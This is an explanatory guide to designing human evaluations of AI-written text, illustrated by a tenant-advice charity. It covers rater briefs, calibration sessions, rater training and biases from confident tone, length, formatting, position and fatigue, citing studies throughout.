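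Many papers don't publish the brief given to raters, and published briefs are often faulty. Ruan, Wang and Wan (2024), in *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines*, found 677 conference papers with a human evaluation, of which only 202 (30%) had released the brief. Trained students checked 227 briefs from these papers and found at least one fault in 77%. The most common faults were a vague task description and an unexplained rating scale. Some briefs also assumed knowledge that raters might not have, gave no rule for unusual cases or favoured one result. Ruan and colleagues did not test how far each fault changed the ratings, so we can't infer from the 77% how many evaluations reached a wrong result.

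### Purpose, reader and context

The brief should open with what the evaluation is for and who will read the text. An adviser who imagines a colleague reading the answer may accept a term such as "possession order" that would confuse a tenant. Raters can't judge some criteria without this information. Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) had people compare answers to search queries in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*. They left out clarity because it depends on what the user needs, and the queries came with no description of those needs.

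Raters also need to know what they may assume about the person asking. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed more often when a conversation lacked context, but nobody tested whether adding the missing facts would help. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tried adding context to questions that developers use to compare AI models, such as "Is coffee good for you?" Language models wrote follow-up questions with plausible answers, which might establish, for example, that the person has high blood pressure. Each original question received about nine such details on average.

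Paid participants then compared two AI answers, chose one or declared a tie, and gave a reason. Three people judged each pair. In the table, agreement is the average share of the three who gave the most common verdict. The wins are percentages of the questions on which a majority agreed, and the rest were ties.

| | Nobody had the details | Only the raters had them | Raters and models had them |
|---|---|---|---|
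| Agreement, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Agreement, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% |
| Agreement, Gemma 2 and Jamba 1.5 | 71.3% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| Wins, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40 to 49 | 41 to 51 | 53 to 33 |
| Wins, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 | 59 to 38 | 46 to 36 | 56 to 24 |
| Wins, Gemma 2 and Jamba 1.5 | 39 to 54 | 37 to 50 | 49 to 34 |

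Agreement rose for every pair of models, but only the increase from 66.0% to 74.7% was statistically significant. The initial 66.0% was only slightly above the 63% or so that three raters would average on this measure if they chose at random among the two answers and a tie.

Malaviya and colleagues stress that context can reverse a ranking. With human raters, it did so for two of the three pairs of models when the models also had the context and so wrote different answers, but for none when only the raters had it. When AI models were the judges, giving context only to them reversed the order in all three pairs, although one pair had started almost level. The human rankings also depend on few questions. Without context, GPT-4o won 33 and lost 40, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

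When raters had the details, the share of reasons that concerned surface matters such as style or length fell by five to seven percentage points. These raters also first recorded whether each answer satisfied each detail, so the study can't separate the effect of the context from the effect of the checklist.

The charity has to decide which of these situations to test. If advisers know that a tenant is a lodger but the system did not, they will partly be judging whether the system guessed correctly. If the system knew too, they can judge how well it used the fact. The charity's website gives the system only the tenant's message, so advisers should see only that message. The brief should tell them to consider all the tenants who could plausibly have sent it, so that they don't each imagine a different one.

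### One definition for each criterion

Each criterion should cover one quality. Ruan and colleagues reproduce a real brief in which raters had to choose the caption that was more "descriptive and/or figurative". A rater comparing a plain, detailed caption with a striking metaphor could not have known which to choose.

Raters can apply everyday questions more easily than technical terms. Gienapp and colleagues asked raters which response was easier to follow instead of using the term "logical coherence", and which looked at more aspects of the topic instead of using "broad coverage". They left out factual correctness because raters would have needed to compare each answer closely with its sources.

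Some definitions can include a test. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) examined whether AI text was faithful to a source document. For news summaries, raters asked whether they could truthfully put "according to the news article" in front of the summary. If the summary had changed even a small detail, the answer was no.

Before they saw the source document, these raters had to say whether they could understand the AI text on its own. Rashkin and colleagues found this order crucial, because raters who can see the source may use it to fill gaps in the text. Similarly, the charity should have tenants write down what they would do next before they see any other question about the answer. A later question might reveal what the answer was meant to tell them.

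### What each response format records

The response format determines how much of a rater's judgement reaches the analyst.

| Format | What the rater has to do | What the analyst can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Single rating, such as a score from 1 to 5 | Keep a standard in mind and apply it to every text | Why the text received that score, or whether one rater's 3 is another's 4 |
| Pairwise comparison | Read two texts and choose the better one | Whether either text is good enough to use |
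| Error marking | Find each fault and label its type and seriousness | How the text works as a whole, including its strengths |
| Yes-or-no items | Decide whether the text meets a stated condition | How narrowly it passed or failed, and anything the list leaves out |

Gienapp and colleagues compared single ratings with pairwise comparisons as part of CrowdRAG-25, a collection of answers to search queries. The collection has six answers on each of 301 topics, three written by people and three by GPT-4o. The researchers paid 420 people to judge 1,352 pairs of answers on 65 of these topics. Five people answered seven questions about each pair, such as which answer explained things in more detail. In a smaller check, five people rated each of 47 single answers for the same seven qualities on four-point scales.

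Krippendorff's alpha for the pairwise judgements averaged only 0.19 before screening. Gienapp and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate each rater's competence and removed roughly the lowest quarter, which raised alpha to 0.41. Single ratings reached only 0.21 after the same correction. This supports pairwise judgements, but the two formats covered different samples of text, and alpha tends to be higher when the texts differ more. The model also estimates competence largely from agreement with other raters, so removing low scorers was bound to raise alpha. A new panel's alpha will probably be closer to 0.19 until its raters have been screened.

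Comparing n systems in pairs takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons per question, so six systems need 15 comparisons instead of six single ratings. At the rates Gienapp and colleagues paid, having five people judge six answers on all seven qualities would cost about $32 with pairwise comparisons and $26 with single ratings. The charity has only two systems, so it would need one comparison per question.

However, pairwise comparisons can't support either of the charity's claims. Tenants might prefer system B's answers on nearly every question and still not know what to do next. The charity could also learn that A's answers are safer than B's without learning whether more than 5% of A's answers contain serious errors.

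Error marking gives more detail, but somebody still has to decide how much each error matters. If advisers find three misspellings in one answer and a wrong notice period in another, a simple count would rank the second answer higher, even though its error could lead to a tenant losing their home. Ye, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Evaluation of GPT-5, Grok 4, and DeepSeek R1*, combined two formats to deal with this. Four laboratory doctors scored AI interpretations of blood counts from 1 to 5 and separately recorded invented facts and unjustified reasoning. The researchers advised them to give no more than 3 to any interpretation with either kind of error. Under such a cap, a 3 can mean a mediocre text or an otherwise excellent one with a dangerous mistake, so the separate record is needed to tell them apart.

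Yes-or-no items are quick to answer, but the results can mislead an analyst when raters see one item only after answering yes to another. Rashkin and colleagues asked raters whether they understood a text and, only if they did, whether the source supported it. For one small language model, raters understood 43% of the answers and found 83% of those supported, so only about 36% of all its answers passed both tests (0.43 × 0.83). After further training, about 87% of the model's answers passed both, although the share of understood answers that were supported had risen only from 83% to 88%.

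The charity could ask its advisers a yes-or-no question about whether an answer contains a serious error, and have them copy out the faulty sentence if it does. Tenants should see one answer at a time and write down what they would do next. If the charity also wants to know which answer tenants prefer, it can add a pairwise question at the end.

### Examples, ties and doubt

Definitions alone may not be enough. *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance* reports that written descriptions of each performance level were insufficient for at least some search dog handlers, and suggests discussion and examples. *Teaching raters to see*, on assessment in health education, recommends contrasting neighbouring levels of quality. An obviously dangerous answer teaches advisers little about where the line is, so the charity should show them two answers close to it, one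 on each side, and explain each verdict. The examples should come from both systems and from questions outside the 100 in the evaluation.

The brief also needs separate options for "no difference", "unsure" and "cannot judge". About a fifth of the pairs in CrowdRAG-25 were so similar that the five raters reached no majority on most questions. Three of the researchers judged 30 of these pairs and chose the neutral option more often than the paid raters, who tended to avoid it. Raters may feel expected to find a difference, so the brief should say that "no difference" is acceptable.

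"Cannot judge" should have a narrow meaning, or raters may use it to skip difficult texts. Rashkin and colleagues reserved it for cases such as corrupted text or a source document that required expert knowledge. In one of their tests, raters set aside between 4% and 8.5% of the items, depending on the system. The charity should report this percentage for each system, because a system could look better if more of its difficult answers were left out.

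### Repairing a weak brief

Here is part of a weak brief for the charity's advisers, with a repair for each line.

| Weak brief | Problem | Repaired brief |
|---|---|---|
| "Help us test our exciting new advice system." | Advisers learn what the charity hopes to find, but not who will read the answers | "Tenants will read these answers on our website, often without any other advice." |
| "Think about the tenant's situation." | Each adviser imagines a different tenant | "You will see exactly what the tenant wrote. Consider any tenant who could plausibly have sent it." |
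| "Score the answer's accuracy and quality from 1 to 5." | Two qualities share one score, and nobody knows what a 3 means | "Could a false statement or missing fact cause a tenant who follows this answer to lose money or their home? Ignore spelling, tone and length." |
| "Comment if you wish." | The charity can't trace a verdict to its cause | "If yes, copy the sentence or write what is missing, and describe the harm." |
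| "If in doubt, use your professional judgement." | A confident verdict looks the same as a guess | "If you are still unsure after checking the law, choose the likelier verdict and tick 'unsure'. If the subject is outside your knowledge, choose 'cannot judge'." |
| No rule about retaliation | Advisers apply their own rules without saying so | "If the only fault is a missing warning that the landlord may retaliate, answer no and tick 'no warning'." |

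The last repair lets the charity count serious errors with and without the missing warnings, which it needed to do when two advisers disagreed about system A. The repair does not settle whether the warning is essential.

The repaired brief is longer, but it should not keep growing to cover every case. Ruan and colleagues count needless complexity as a fault, and found more of it in briefs written by a language model than in those from published papers. If a rule would affect only one answer in 500, the charity can leave it out of the brief and deal with that answer separately.

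### Running a calibration session

Before the real ratings, Rashkin and colleagues ran a pilot of 50 to 100 items in which raters had to justify every verdict in writing. The researchers looked for common errors, gave feedback and changed the instructions. They then checked more ratings, ruled on difficult cases that the raters had collected, and added the recurring ones to the brief.

The charity could organise its own session like this:

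1. Each adviser rates the same 20 answers alone and gives a reason for each verdict. The charity keeps these ratings.
2. The organiser calculates agreement for each criterion and picks out the disputed answers, along with a few on which everyone agreed.
3. Advisers explain their verdicts, starting with the least senior, and the organiser doesn't say which verdict they prefer.
4. The group decides whether each dispute came from a slip, a missing fact, an unclear definition or a difference of principle.
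5. The organiser rewrites unclear definitions and gives everyone the new text. An agreement that exists only in the advisers' memories can't help anyone who joins later.
6. Everyone rates a fresh set of answers alone, using the revised brief.

The retest needs new answers because advisers may remember what the group decided about the old ones. The charity should also look at each adviser's change separately. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) reports the percentage-point change in how often each of seven raters matched an agreed answer key, from before a workshop to after it. The charity can do the same for questions that the law settles, but it has no key for the others.

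The doctors in the study by Ye and colleagues repeated a 20-report practice exercise until they reached consensus and a kappa of at least 0.7. Reliability in the main evaluation was mostly good but varied by criterion. The lowest ICC was 0.602, for two junior doctors judging the clarity of GPT-5's interpretations. That figure is for the average of both doctors' scores, and the equivalent for one doctor is about 0.43.

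Raters who repeat a small exercise until they pass are also more likely to pass by luck. Suppose two advisers accept or reject answers, chance agreement is 50%, and their true kappa is 0.5, so they agree on 75% of answers in the long run. To reach a kappa of 0.7 on 20 answers, they must agree on at least 17. They have about a 23% chance of doing so in one round and a 53% chance at least once in three rounds. The charity should set the number of rounds in advance, use a larger set for the final retest and publish the agreement from every round.

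Average agreement can also hide raters who haven't improved. *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (Beckman, Burke and colleagues, 2024) trained four students to mark written answers as incorrect, partly correct or essentially correct. On the first day, the students marked answers from 63 people with only a model solution and spoken guidance to help them. They then watched a training session, wrote rubrics in pairs and tried out each other's rubrics. On the fifth day, they marked new answers with a detailed rubric that experts had developed, and they marked the same answers again in week 10, after a summer of other grading work.

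The table shows each student's agreement with the instructor, measured by a weighted kappa that counts a two-level disagreement as four times as serious as a one-level disagreement.

| Student | Day 1 | Day 5 | Week 10 | Agreement with own day 5 marks in week 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| F | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| G | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| H | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

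Three students improved in the first week, and only F improved noticeably after that. H, who had the most experience with statistics, started with marks closest to the instructor's and did not improve. E's marks agreed with E's own earlier marks no better than with the instructor's, so explaining the instructor's standard again might not have helped much. E may have needed practice in applying any standard consistently.

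The better rubric was introduced at the same time as the training, so Beckman and colleagues can't say which caused the improvement. The students reported that rubrics made decisions easier but left them less room to give the benefit of the doubt. If the charity changes its brief after advisers have rated half the answers, the change may make the second half look worse, so the charity should finish revising the brief before the real ratings start.

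### What training changes

Brief training can change what raters notice without making them much more accurate. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked online workers whether stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or from GPT-3, a language model of the time. Untrained workers were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The researchers then gave separate groups of workers one of three kinds of training:

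- Written instructions told workers to look for repetition and factual errors and not to rely on grammar or style. Accuracy was 52%.
- Three practice texts came with the correct answer and an explanation after each guess. Accuracy was 55%.
- Three practice pairs each put a human text beside a GPT-3 text with the same opening, again with answers and explanations. Accuracy was 53%.

Only the practice texts produced a significant improvement overall, and the improvement was not significant for stories, news or recipes separately. Agreement stayed close to chance. But with the practice texts, the share of workers' comments about content rose from 25% to 50%, while the share about form fell from 47% to 33%.

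Each worker judged only five texts, so longer training might have achieved more. Later evidence suggests that longer training alone isn't enough. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), trainee linguists spent a semester learning to label evaluative language, with homework and group discussion, but they still agreed too little for the researchers to consider the labels reliable enough to train a classifier. The labels came from a specialised linguistic theory, which may be harder to apply than a definition of a serious housing error.

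Psychologists who study performance reviews at work have tested rater training for much longer. The method with the best evidence is frame-of-reference training, which teaches raters a shared idea of good and poor performance. Raters learn what each criterion means, see examples at different levels, practise scoring, then compare their scores and reasons with those of experts. *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019) cites two reviews of the training's effect on accuracy. A 1994 review estimated the benefit at 0.83 standard deviations. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) covered more than four times as many studies and estimated it at 0.50. If accuracy follows a normal distribution, a benefit of 0.50 makes the average trained rater more accurate than about 69% of untrained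 ones.

Practice seems to be an important part of the method. *Rater training*, an experiment with a more demanding control group than earlier studies, found that repeated practice ratings improved accuracy. A charity with one hour for training should therefore keep the presentation short and have advisers spend most of the time rating.

Warning raters about their likely errors is less dependable. In rater error training, people learn about habits such as being too generous or letting a first impression affect every score. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues report that this can reduce those habits yet lower accuracy. A rater who has learned to distrust high scores may mark down texts that deserve them. In their own experiments, with 85 students and 42 employees, people who had this training knew more about biases. But raters who had received every kind of training together came closest to the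 experts' scores for a filmed employee's work. If the charity simply tells its advisers not to be lenient, they may reject more texts without judging them more accurately.

Rater training has had less encouraging results in clinical examinations than in performance reviews. Thampy, Callanan and colleagues (2026), in *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, reviewed 20 studies of training for examiners of medical and other health students. Some found modest gains in reliability or accuracy, while others found little change or harsher marking. In a 1980 experiment by Newble and colleagues, which the review describes, 18 examiners received no training, half an hour of it or two and a half hours. When they marked the same videos again two months later, the training had not significantly improved their agreement. Where training did help, the benefit was clearest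 for borderline performances, which is another reason for raters to practise on borderline answers.

### When training teaches the designer's opinion

If the person who designed the evaluation also chooses the examples and leads the discussion, raters may learn to repeat that person's opinion. They will then agree with each other more often, even if the opinion is wrong.

Research on frame-of-reference training can't rule this out, because it usually measures accuracy as closeness to experts' scores. *Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness Using Performance Schema Accuracy* found that the training brought raters' idea of good performance closer to a chosen reference. That helps if the reference is sound, but the same method could presumably spread a poor one. Beckman and colleagues acknowledge that their students may have become like-minded after a summer together.

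The charity's result could depend on this, because system A met the limit on serious errors only if a warning about retaliation was optional. A would pass if the organiser taught every adviser that the warning was optional, and fail if the organiser taught them that it was required. Agreement would be excellent either way, so the advisers' ratings would appear to confirm a decision the organiser had made.

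The objection is weaker for questions with a correct answer. If an adviser is wrong about a notice period, showing them the statute corrects the error, and it doesn't matter that the organiser agrees with the statute. Training is also reasonable when the claim is explicitly about a published standard, because the raters' job is then to apply it. Training is hardest to defend for judgement calls, where an unusual view may reflect real knowledge. *Guidelines*, a set of recommendations for observing trainee doctors, makes this point about assessors whose personal emphases rest on strong evidence, though it still recommends training towards common standards.

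The charity shouldn't train tenants to reach a shared verdict, because it wants to know how people without legal training understand an answer. A few examples can easily change what readers pay attention to, as Clark and colleagues' practice texts show. Tenants should practise using the form on an unrelated text, such as a recipe, and the charity shouldn't tell them what a good housing answer looks like.

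To check whether the training session taught advisers anything that is not in the brief, the charity can give the final brief to a few equally qualified advisers who did not attend, and have both groups rate the same 40 answers. If the newcomers find many more or fewer serious errors, the charity asks them for their reasons. Some differences will come from unclear wording in the brief, which the charity can fix before the real ratings begin. If the trained advisers are following a rule that is not in the brief, the charity should either add the rule and publish it as its own policy, or remove it from the training and let advisers disagree.

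## Biases from style, order and rating habits

The charity's advisers now have a clear brief, but an answer's style can still sway them. If B writes more confidently than A, advisers may miss more of B's errors, and the charity could then choose the more dangerous system.

Whether such an influence is a bias depends on the criterion. Bold type that helps a tenant find a deadline is a strength if the criterion is whether tenants know what to do next. It causes a bias if an adviser is judging whether the deadline is correct and the bold type makes them more likely to believe it is.

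### Confident wording

People often assume that a confident speaker is knowledgeable, so raters have less reason to check a confident answer. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested this by giving models, now several generations old, hidden instructions to answer cautiously or authoritatively. Paid raters marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The table excludes refusals.

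| Tone requested | Answers with a factual error, paid raters | Answers with a factual error, researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The paid raters thought the authoritative answers were the most accurate, but the researchers found the most errors in them. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so their percentages are imprecise. The instructions also changed more than the tone, since cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong.

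Park, Deng and colleagues (2025, *Critical or Compliant?*) isolated tone better by changing only words such as "might" and "definitely". Each of 800 participants saw one picture of a social situation with an AI model's explanation of whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers had put errors into most of the explanations. An error was reported by 50.4% of participants with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. These figures appear to include the explanations without errors, so the drop may be partly due to fewer participants reporting errors that weren't there.

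The newer experiment therefore supports the older one on the direction of the effect, though it tested moral judgements about pictures, which are very different from housing law. Participants' stated trust in the AI system hardly changed with its tone, so the charity couldn't detect this bias by asking advisers how much they trusted each answer.

It is safer to keep each answer's wording and make advisers look up the claims in it than to have an editor rewrite every answer in the same neutral tone. Rewriting takes time and can change the advice. For example, changing "you may have a defence" to "you have a defence" makes a different legal claim.

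### Length and factual errors

A long answer looks thorough, and raters can see its length at a glance, whereas checking its facts takes effort. For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, varying the length, the factual errors and the quality of the English, and edited the answers by hand where GPT-4 had not followed instructions. Crowd workers and a second group of 20 people with a master's degree from an English-speaking country compared the answers in pairs. Wu and Aji call the second group experts, but they were not specialists in the questions' subjects.

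The ratings below use the same scale as Arena's.

| Answer | Crowd workers | Graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major errors, about 50 words | 937 | 832 |

When crowd workers judged, halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by 121 points, while adding several major errors lowered it by 66. When graduates judged, the same changes lowered it by 133 and 270 points respectively. Counting ties as half a win, a long answer with major errors would win about 58% of comparisons with a short correct one among crowd workers, but about 31% among graduates. The graduates judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, so the ratings based on their judgments are less precise.

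The errors were obvious ones, such as recommending ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress. The crowd workers probably missed such errors, rather than noticing them and still preferring the extra detail. When Wu and Aji asked about accuracy separately in a second experiment, the crowd workers rated short correct answers at 963 and short answers with major errors at 955.

Specialists respond to length too. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, asked 51 lawyers to judge legal documents that an AI model had written to three levels of quality. The better document was nearly always the longer one. Twelve of the lawyers later rejudged 300 of the pairs they had compared, after the researchers had replaced the weaker document with a version that was longer than the better one. For example, if the better document had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the new version had about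 1,300. The lawyers chose the better document in 43.7% of these pairs, down from 70.3% the first time.

An evaluator can't apply a length correction from one language to another. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, reports that people preferred longer answers most often in Hindi, where they chose the longer answer as more relevant 85.6% of the time. That figure doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of content.

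### Separating length from substance

Yang and colleagues used a simple model to estimate how much of the lawyers' preference went with length. Let Q be the advantage that the better document has for other reasons, and L the advantage it gains from being longer. If being shorter hurts it as much as being longer helps, then:

before the change: 0.5 + Q + L = 0.703

after the change: 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

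Subtracting the second equation from the first gives L = 0.133, which leaves Q = 0.070. About two thirds of the better document's original lead was therefore associated with length, with a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 94%.

L can reflect real improvement as well as bias. The longer version of the weaker document may have contained more useful analysis, and the lawyers may have been right to reward it. The model also rests on the assumption that only the document's length changed.

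Matched texts can separate the two if the extra words add no information. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers so that the two versions differed mainly in one feature: length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred averaged −0.12 across features, so people did not generally reward these features for their own sake.

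It is hard to write two versions of an answer that differ only in length. In one of the paper's examples, the short version is that exercise "improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress". The padded version also includes jogging, a daily target of 30 minutes and a hormone, all of which a reader might find useful.

The charity could test for length bias with three versions of 20 answers: a short one, one padded with repetition and pleasantries, and one as long as the padded version but with more useful facts. An adviser checks that the short and padded versions give the same advice, and a different group of tenants rates each version. Suppose the average helpfulness scores are 3.4, 3.7 and 4.2. The 0.3 points gained from padding are length bias, and the further 0.5 points come from the added information. If the charity compared only the short and informative versions,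 it would see a gap of 0.8 points but couldn't tell how much was due to length. At 15 minutes for each set of three, the adviser would need five hours, and the charity would have to recruit extra tenants.

Statistical control is cheaper because it uses ratings that the charity already has. For pairwise comparisons, an analyst can fit a model like this:

log-odds that B wins = difference in quality + b × difference in length

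Here b is the advantage per unit of extra length. The analyst then estimates how often B would win if both answers were equally long.

Adjusting for length only works if the data include enough pairs in which the shorter answer is better. In 99.3% of the original comparisons by Yang and colleagues, the longer document was the one written to a higher standard. No adjustment could have separated length from quality in those data, so the researchers had to create new documents.

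Controlling for length can also remove real differences in quality. Suppose B uses an extra 60 words to explain how to contact the council, and tenants prefer B for that reason. The model may attribute that preference to length, in which case B's lead will shrink or disappear. The adjusted result then describes a hypothetical version of B without its most useful paragraph. The charity should publish both the raw and the adjusted result, and use matched texts if the two results favour different systems.

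### Readability and formatting

Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *Polyrating*, controlled statistically for several features at once. Their method gives each model a basic rating and estimates how many points each feature adds or subtracts. They fitted it to Chatbot Arena votes for human judges and to a separate dataset for AI judges.

The table gives each feature's average effect in rating points, based on how much the two answers in a comparison typically differed. A positive number means the answer with more of the feature did better. For scale, the first and tenth models on Arena were 50 points apart at the time.

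| Feature | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +41 | +48 |
| Appearing first | +3 | +38 |
| Readability | +11 | −4 |
| Formality | −15 | −4 |
| Positive sentiment | +8 | 0 |
| Repetitiveness | −5 | +9 |

Readability and repetitiveness had opposite effects on people and AI judges, so the charity shouldn't use an AI judge's biases to predict its raters' biases. The two columns come from different questions and models, which may explain some of the gaps. The AI judges also date from 2024. The human preference for readable text fits what Marco and colleagues found more recently among mostly lay readers.

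The word "bias" is too strong for some of these effects. People who vote for a readable answer may have understood it better, and one of the charity's claims is about tenants' understanding. For the advisers' claim, the same preference would be a bias if advisers overlooked a wrong notice period because the answer was easy to read.

Newer studies have estimated the effect of formatting, which Dekoninck and colleagues did not. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses a French website similar to Arena. An answer with one standard deviation more bold type had 19% higher odds of winning, enough to raise an even chance to about 54%. Headings were associated with 22% higher odds when analysed alone, but only 9% after adjusting for other formatting, because answers with headings also tend to have lists and bold type. Adjusting for style significantly changed the ratings of 87 of the 116 models.

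In a sample of existing preference data, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one of two answers had a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. People may have preferred those answers because they were better organised, so matched texts are useful here too. In their matched pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues found a stronger preference for lists. They suggest that raters notice a feature more when it is isolated, so a matched test may overstate its effect in ordinary use.

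*Judging the Judges* (2026) reports a weaker preference for formatted text. Two people each compared 30 pairs and chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of five AI judges chose it almost every time. With 60 human verdicts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 70%, so the result is compatible with no human preference.

The charity could show advisers every answer as plain text so that formatting doesn't influence their legal judgments. Removing bold type and headings takes very little effort, but someone has to check that numbered steps and warnings still make sense. Tenants should see the website's formatting, because it is part of what they are judging.

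### Position in a pair

Raters may judge the second answer in a pair against the first, or choose the first by default when tired. The evidence on whether people favour the first answer is inconsistent. Wu and Aji describe their crowd workers as almost unbiased about order in one passage and as clearly favouring the first answer in another. Their graduates leaned towards the second answer. In *Polyrating*, appearing first gave an answer an advantage of 2.7 points (±2.4) with human judges, compared with 38 with AI judges. *PRIMEAPE* also found that AI judges favoured the first position on every criterion and in every language, but this is not evidence about people.

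Position is easy to balance, so the charity doesn't need to know the size of the effect. If it asks tenants to compare 100 pairs, it should put A first in exactly 50. Tossing a coin for each pair could put A first in 60. Suppose two equally good answers each win 54% of the time when shown first and 46% when shown second. If A came first in 60 pairs, it would win 50.8% of the time on average (0.6 × 54 + 0.4 × 46), compared with 50% under exact balance.

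Balancing the order removes its effect from the total but not from any single verdict. To correct each pair, the charity would have to show it in both orders, which would double the number of judgements. Different tenants should judge the pair in each order, because someone who has already compared the answers may remember their first choice.

### Habits that affect every text

Raters also have habits that don't depend on who or what wrote the text. These habits can distort a pass mark however the charity distributes the work, and they can distort a comparison if it distributes the work unevenly.

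#### Halo

A halo effect occurs when one impression of a text influences a rater's scores on every criterion. For example, a rater who finds an answer friendly may also score it higher for clarity. High correlations between criteria aren't enough to prove a halo effect, because a system that is good at one thing may also be good at others.

Hosking and colleagues provide better evidence. They sometimes showed raters an answer that the model had written for a different request. This mismatch should lower the answer's mark for relevance but not for factual accuracy. Yet raters reported more factual errors and more self-contradictions in these answers, even though the instructions told them to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request and to keep the criteria separate. A warning in the brief is therefore unlikely to be enough to prevent this bias.

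Detailed questions can also influence overall scores. People who had just checked an answer for a list of errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely than did people who had not seen the list. If the charity wants an overall impression, it should ask for it before the detailed criteria or ask different people for each. Using different people better prevents one set of answers from influencing the other, but it requires a larger panel.

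#### Severity and leniency

A severe rater scores everything lower than others do, and a lenient one scores everything higher. These differences mostly cancel out when comparing two systems if every rater scores both equally often, but they can bias the comparison if some raters score one system more often than the other.

Suppose a severe adviser finds serious errors in 10% of answers and a lenient one in 4%, whichever system wrote them. The severe adviser rates 70 of B's 100 answers and 30 of A's 100, and the lenient one rates the rest. B will appear to have serious errors in 8.2% of its answers and A in 5.8%, although the systems are equally good. Giving each adviser as many answers from A as from B prevents this and requires only some planning. Statistical methods can also adjust for severity afterwards, but neither remedy determines which adviser has the right standard for the 5% limit.

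#### Avoiding the ends of the scale

Some raters rarely use the highest or lowest score, perhaps because they are saving it for a better or worse text later. This habit, called central tendency, makes systems look more alike. If raters halve every score's distance from 3, the middle of a five-point scale, true averages of 4.6 and 3.4 become 3.8 and 3.2. The ranking stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 1.2 to 0.6, and the better system falls below a pass mark of 4.

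It may help to describe each end of the scale with a realistic example, though writing and testing the examples takes work. Another option is to split a broad score into smaller items. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* awarded points for separate items, and their totals covered the full range. But about three quarters of the comparisons on single items were ties, so the items often did not distinguish better documents from weaker ones.

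#### Anchoring on earlier texts

Raters judge a text partly against the ones they have just read, so an ordinary answer seems better after three bad ones and worse after three excellent ones. In a study by Karpinska and colleagues, crowd workers rated GPT-2's stories lower when human stories appeared beside them.

If advisers read all of A's answers first, they will judge B's against them. The charity should mix the two systems' answers, give each adviser a different random order, and keep the two answers to the same question in separate sessions. Mixing turns a systematic advantage into random error that averages out, although it doesn't stop anchoring. A few practice answers at the start, which don't count, let advisers settle on a standard.

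#### Fatigue

Tired raters read less closely and may rely more on shortcuts such as length. The studies in this section set very different limits on workload. Park and colleagues asked each participant for one judgement, Bharadwaj and colleagues allowed three per study, and Wu and Aji allowed 20. Hosking and colleagues let people take part up to 200 times. A low limit reduces fatigue but requires many more recruits, and people who rate only one text are still learning the task when they finish.

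The charity has too few advisers to give each one so little work. An adviser who rates all 200 answers needs about 17 one-hour sessions. A random order ensures that tiredness affects the ratings of A and B about equally, but tiredness can still change whether a system passes. If B has ten serious errors and advisers find 80% of them when fresh but only 50% when tired, B could fail the 5% limit with fresh advisers but pass with tired ones.

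### Separate passes, time and evidence

Raters who judge accuracy and style together may let one affect the other, and separate questions on the same form don't fully prevent this. When Wu and Aji asked crowd workers about accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, the workers' accuracy ratings were no better than overall ratings at exposing factual errors. The graduates did much better, and their ratings put short correct answers 253 points above short answers with major errors on accuracy, compared with 197 points overall.

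Raters can separate accuracy from style more fully by judging each in its own pass, on different days and with the answers in a new order. The charity already gets most of this benefit because advisers judge errors and tenants judge understanding. If it had only one panel, a second pass at two minutes an answer would add nearly seven hours for each rater.

Time limits can encourage the shortcuts they are meant to prevent. Wu and Aji made crowd workers wait 20 seconds before submitting a verdict. To read two 100-word answers in that time, a worker would have to read 600 words a minute, which is too fast for careful reading and leaves no time to check a fact. A minimum wait can stop people clicking straight through, but it can't ensure that they consider the answers carefully. Park and colleagues found that error detection stayed about the same when they excluded the fastest responses.

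Quick verdicts can also seem more reliable than they are. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* took a median of 1.9 minutes to compare two documents and 4.7 minutes to score one with a rubric. They identified the document written to the higher standard more often when comparing than when scoring, but always choosing the longer document would have identified it almost perfectly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the speed may partly reflect shortcuts like choosing by length. For a legal verdict, the charity should limit the length of each session, not the time for each answer.

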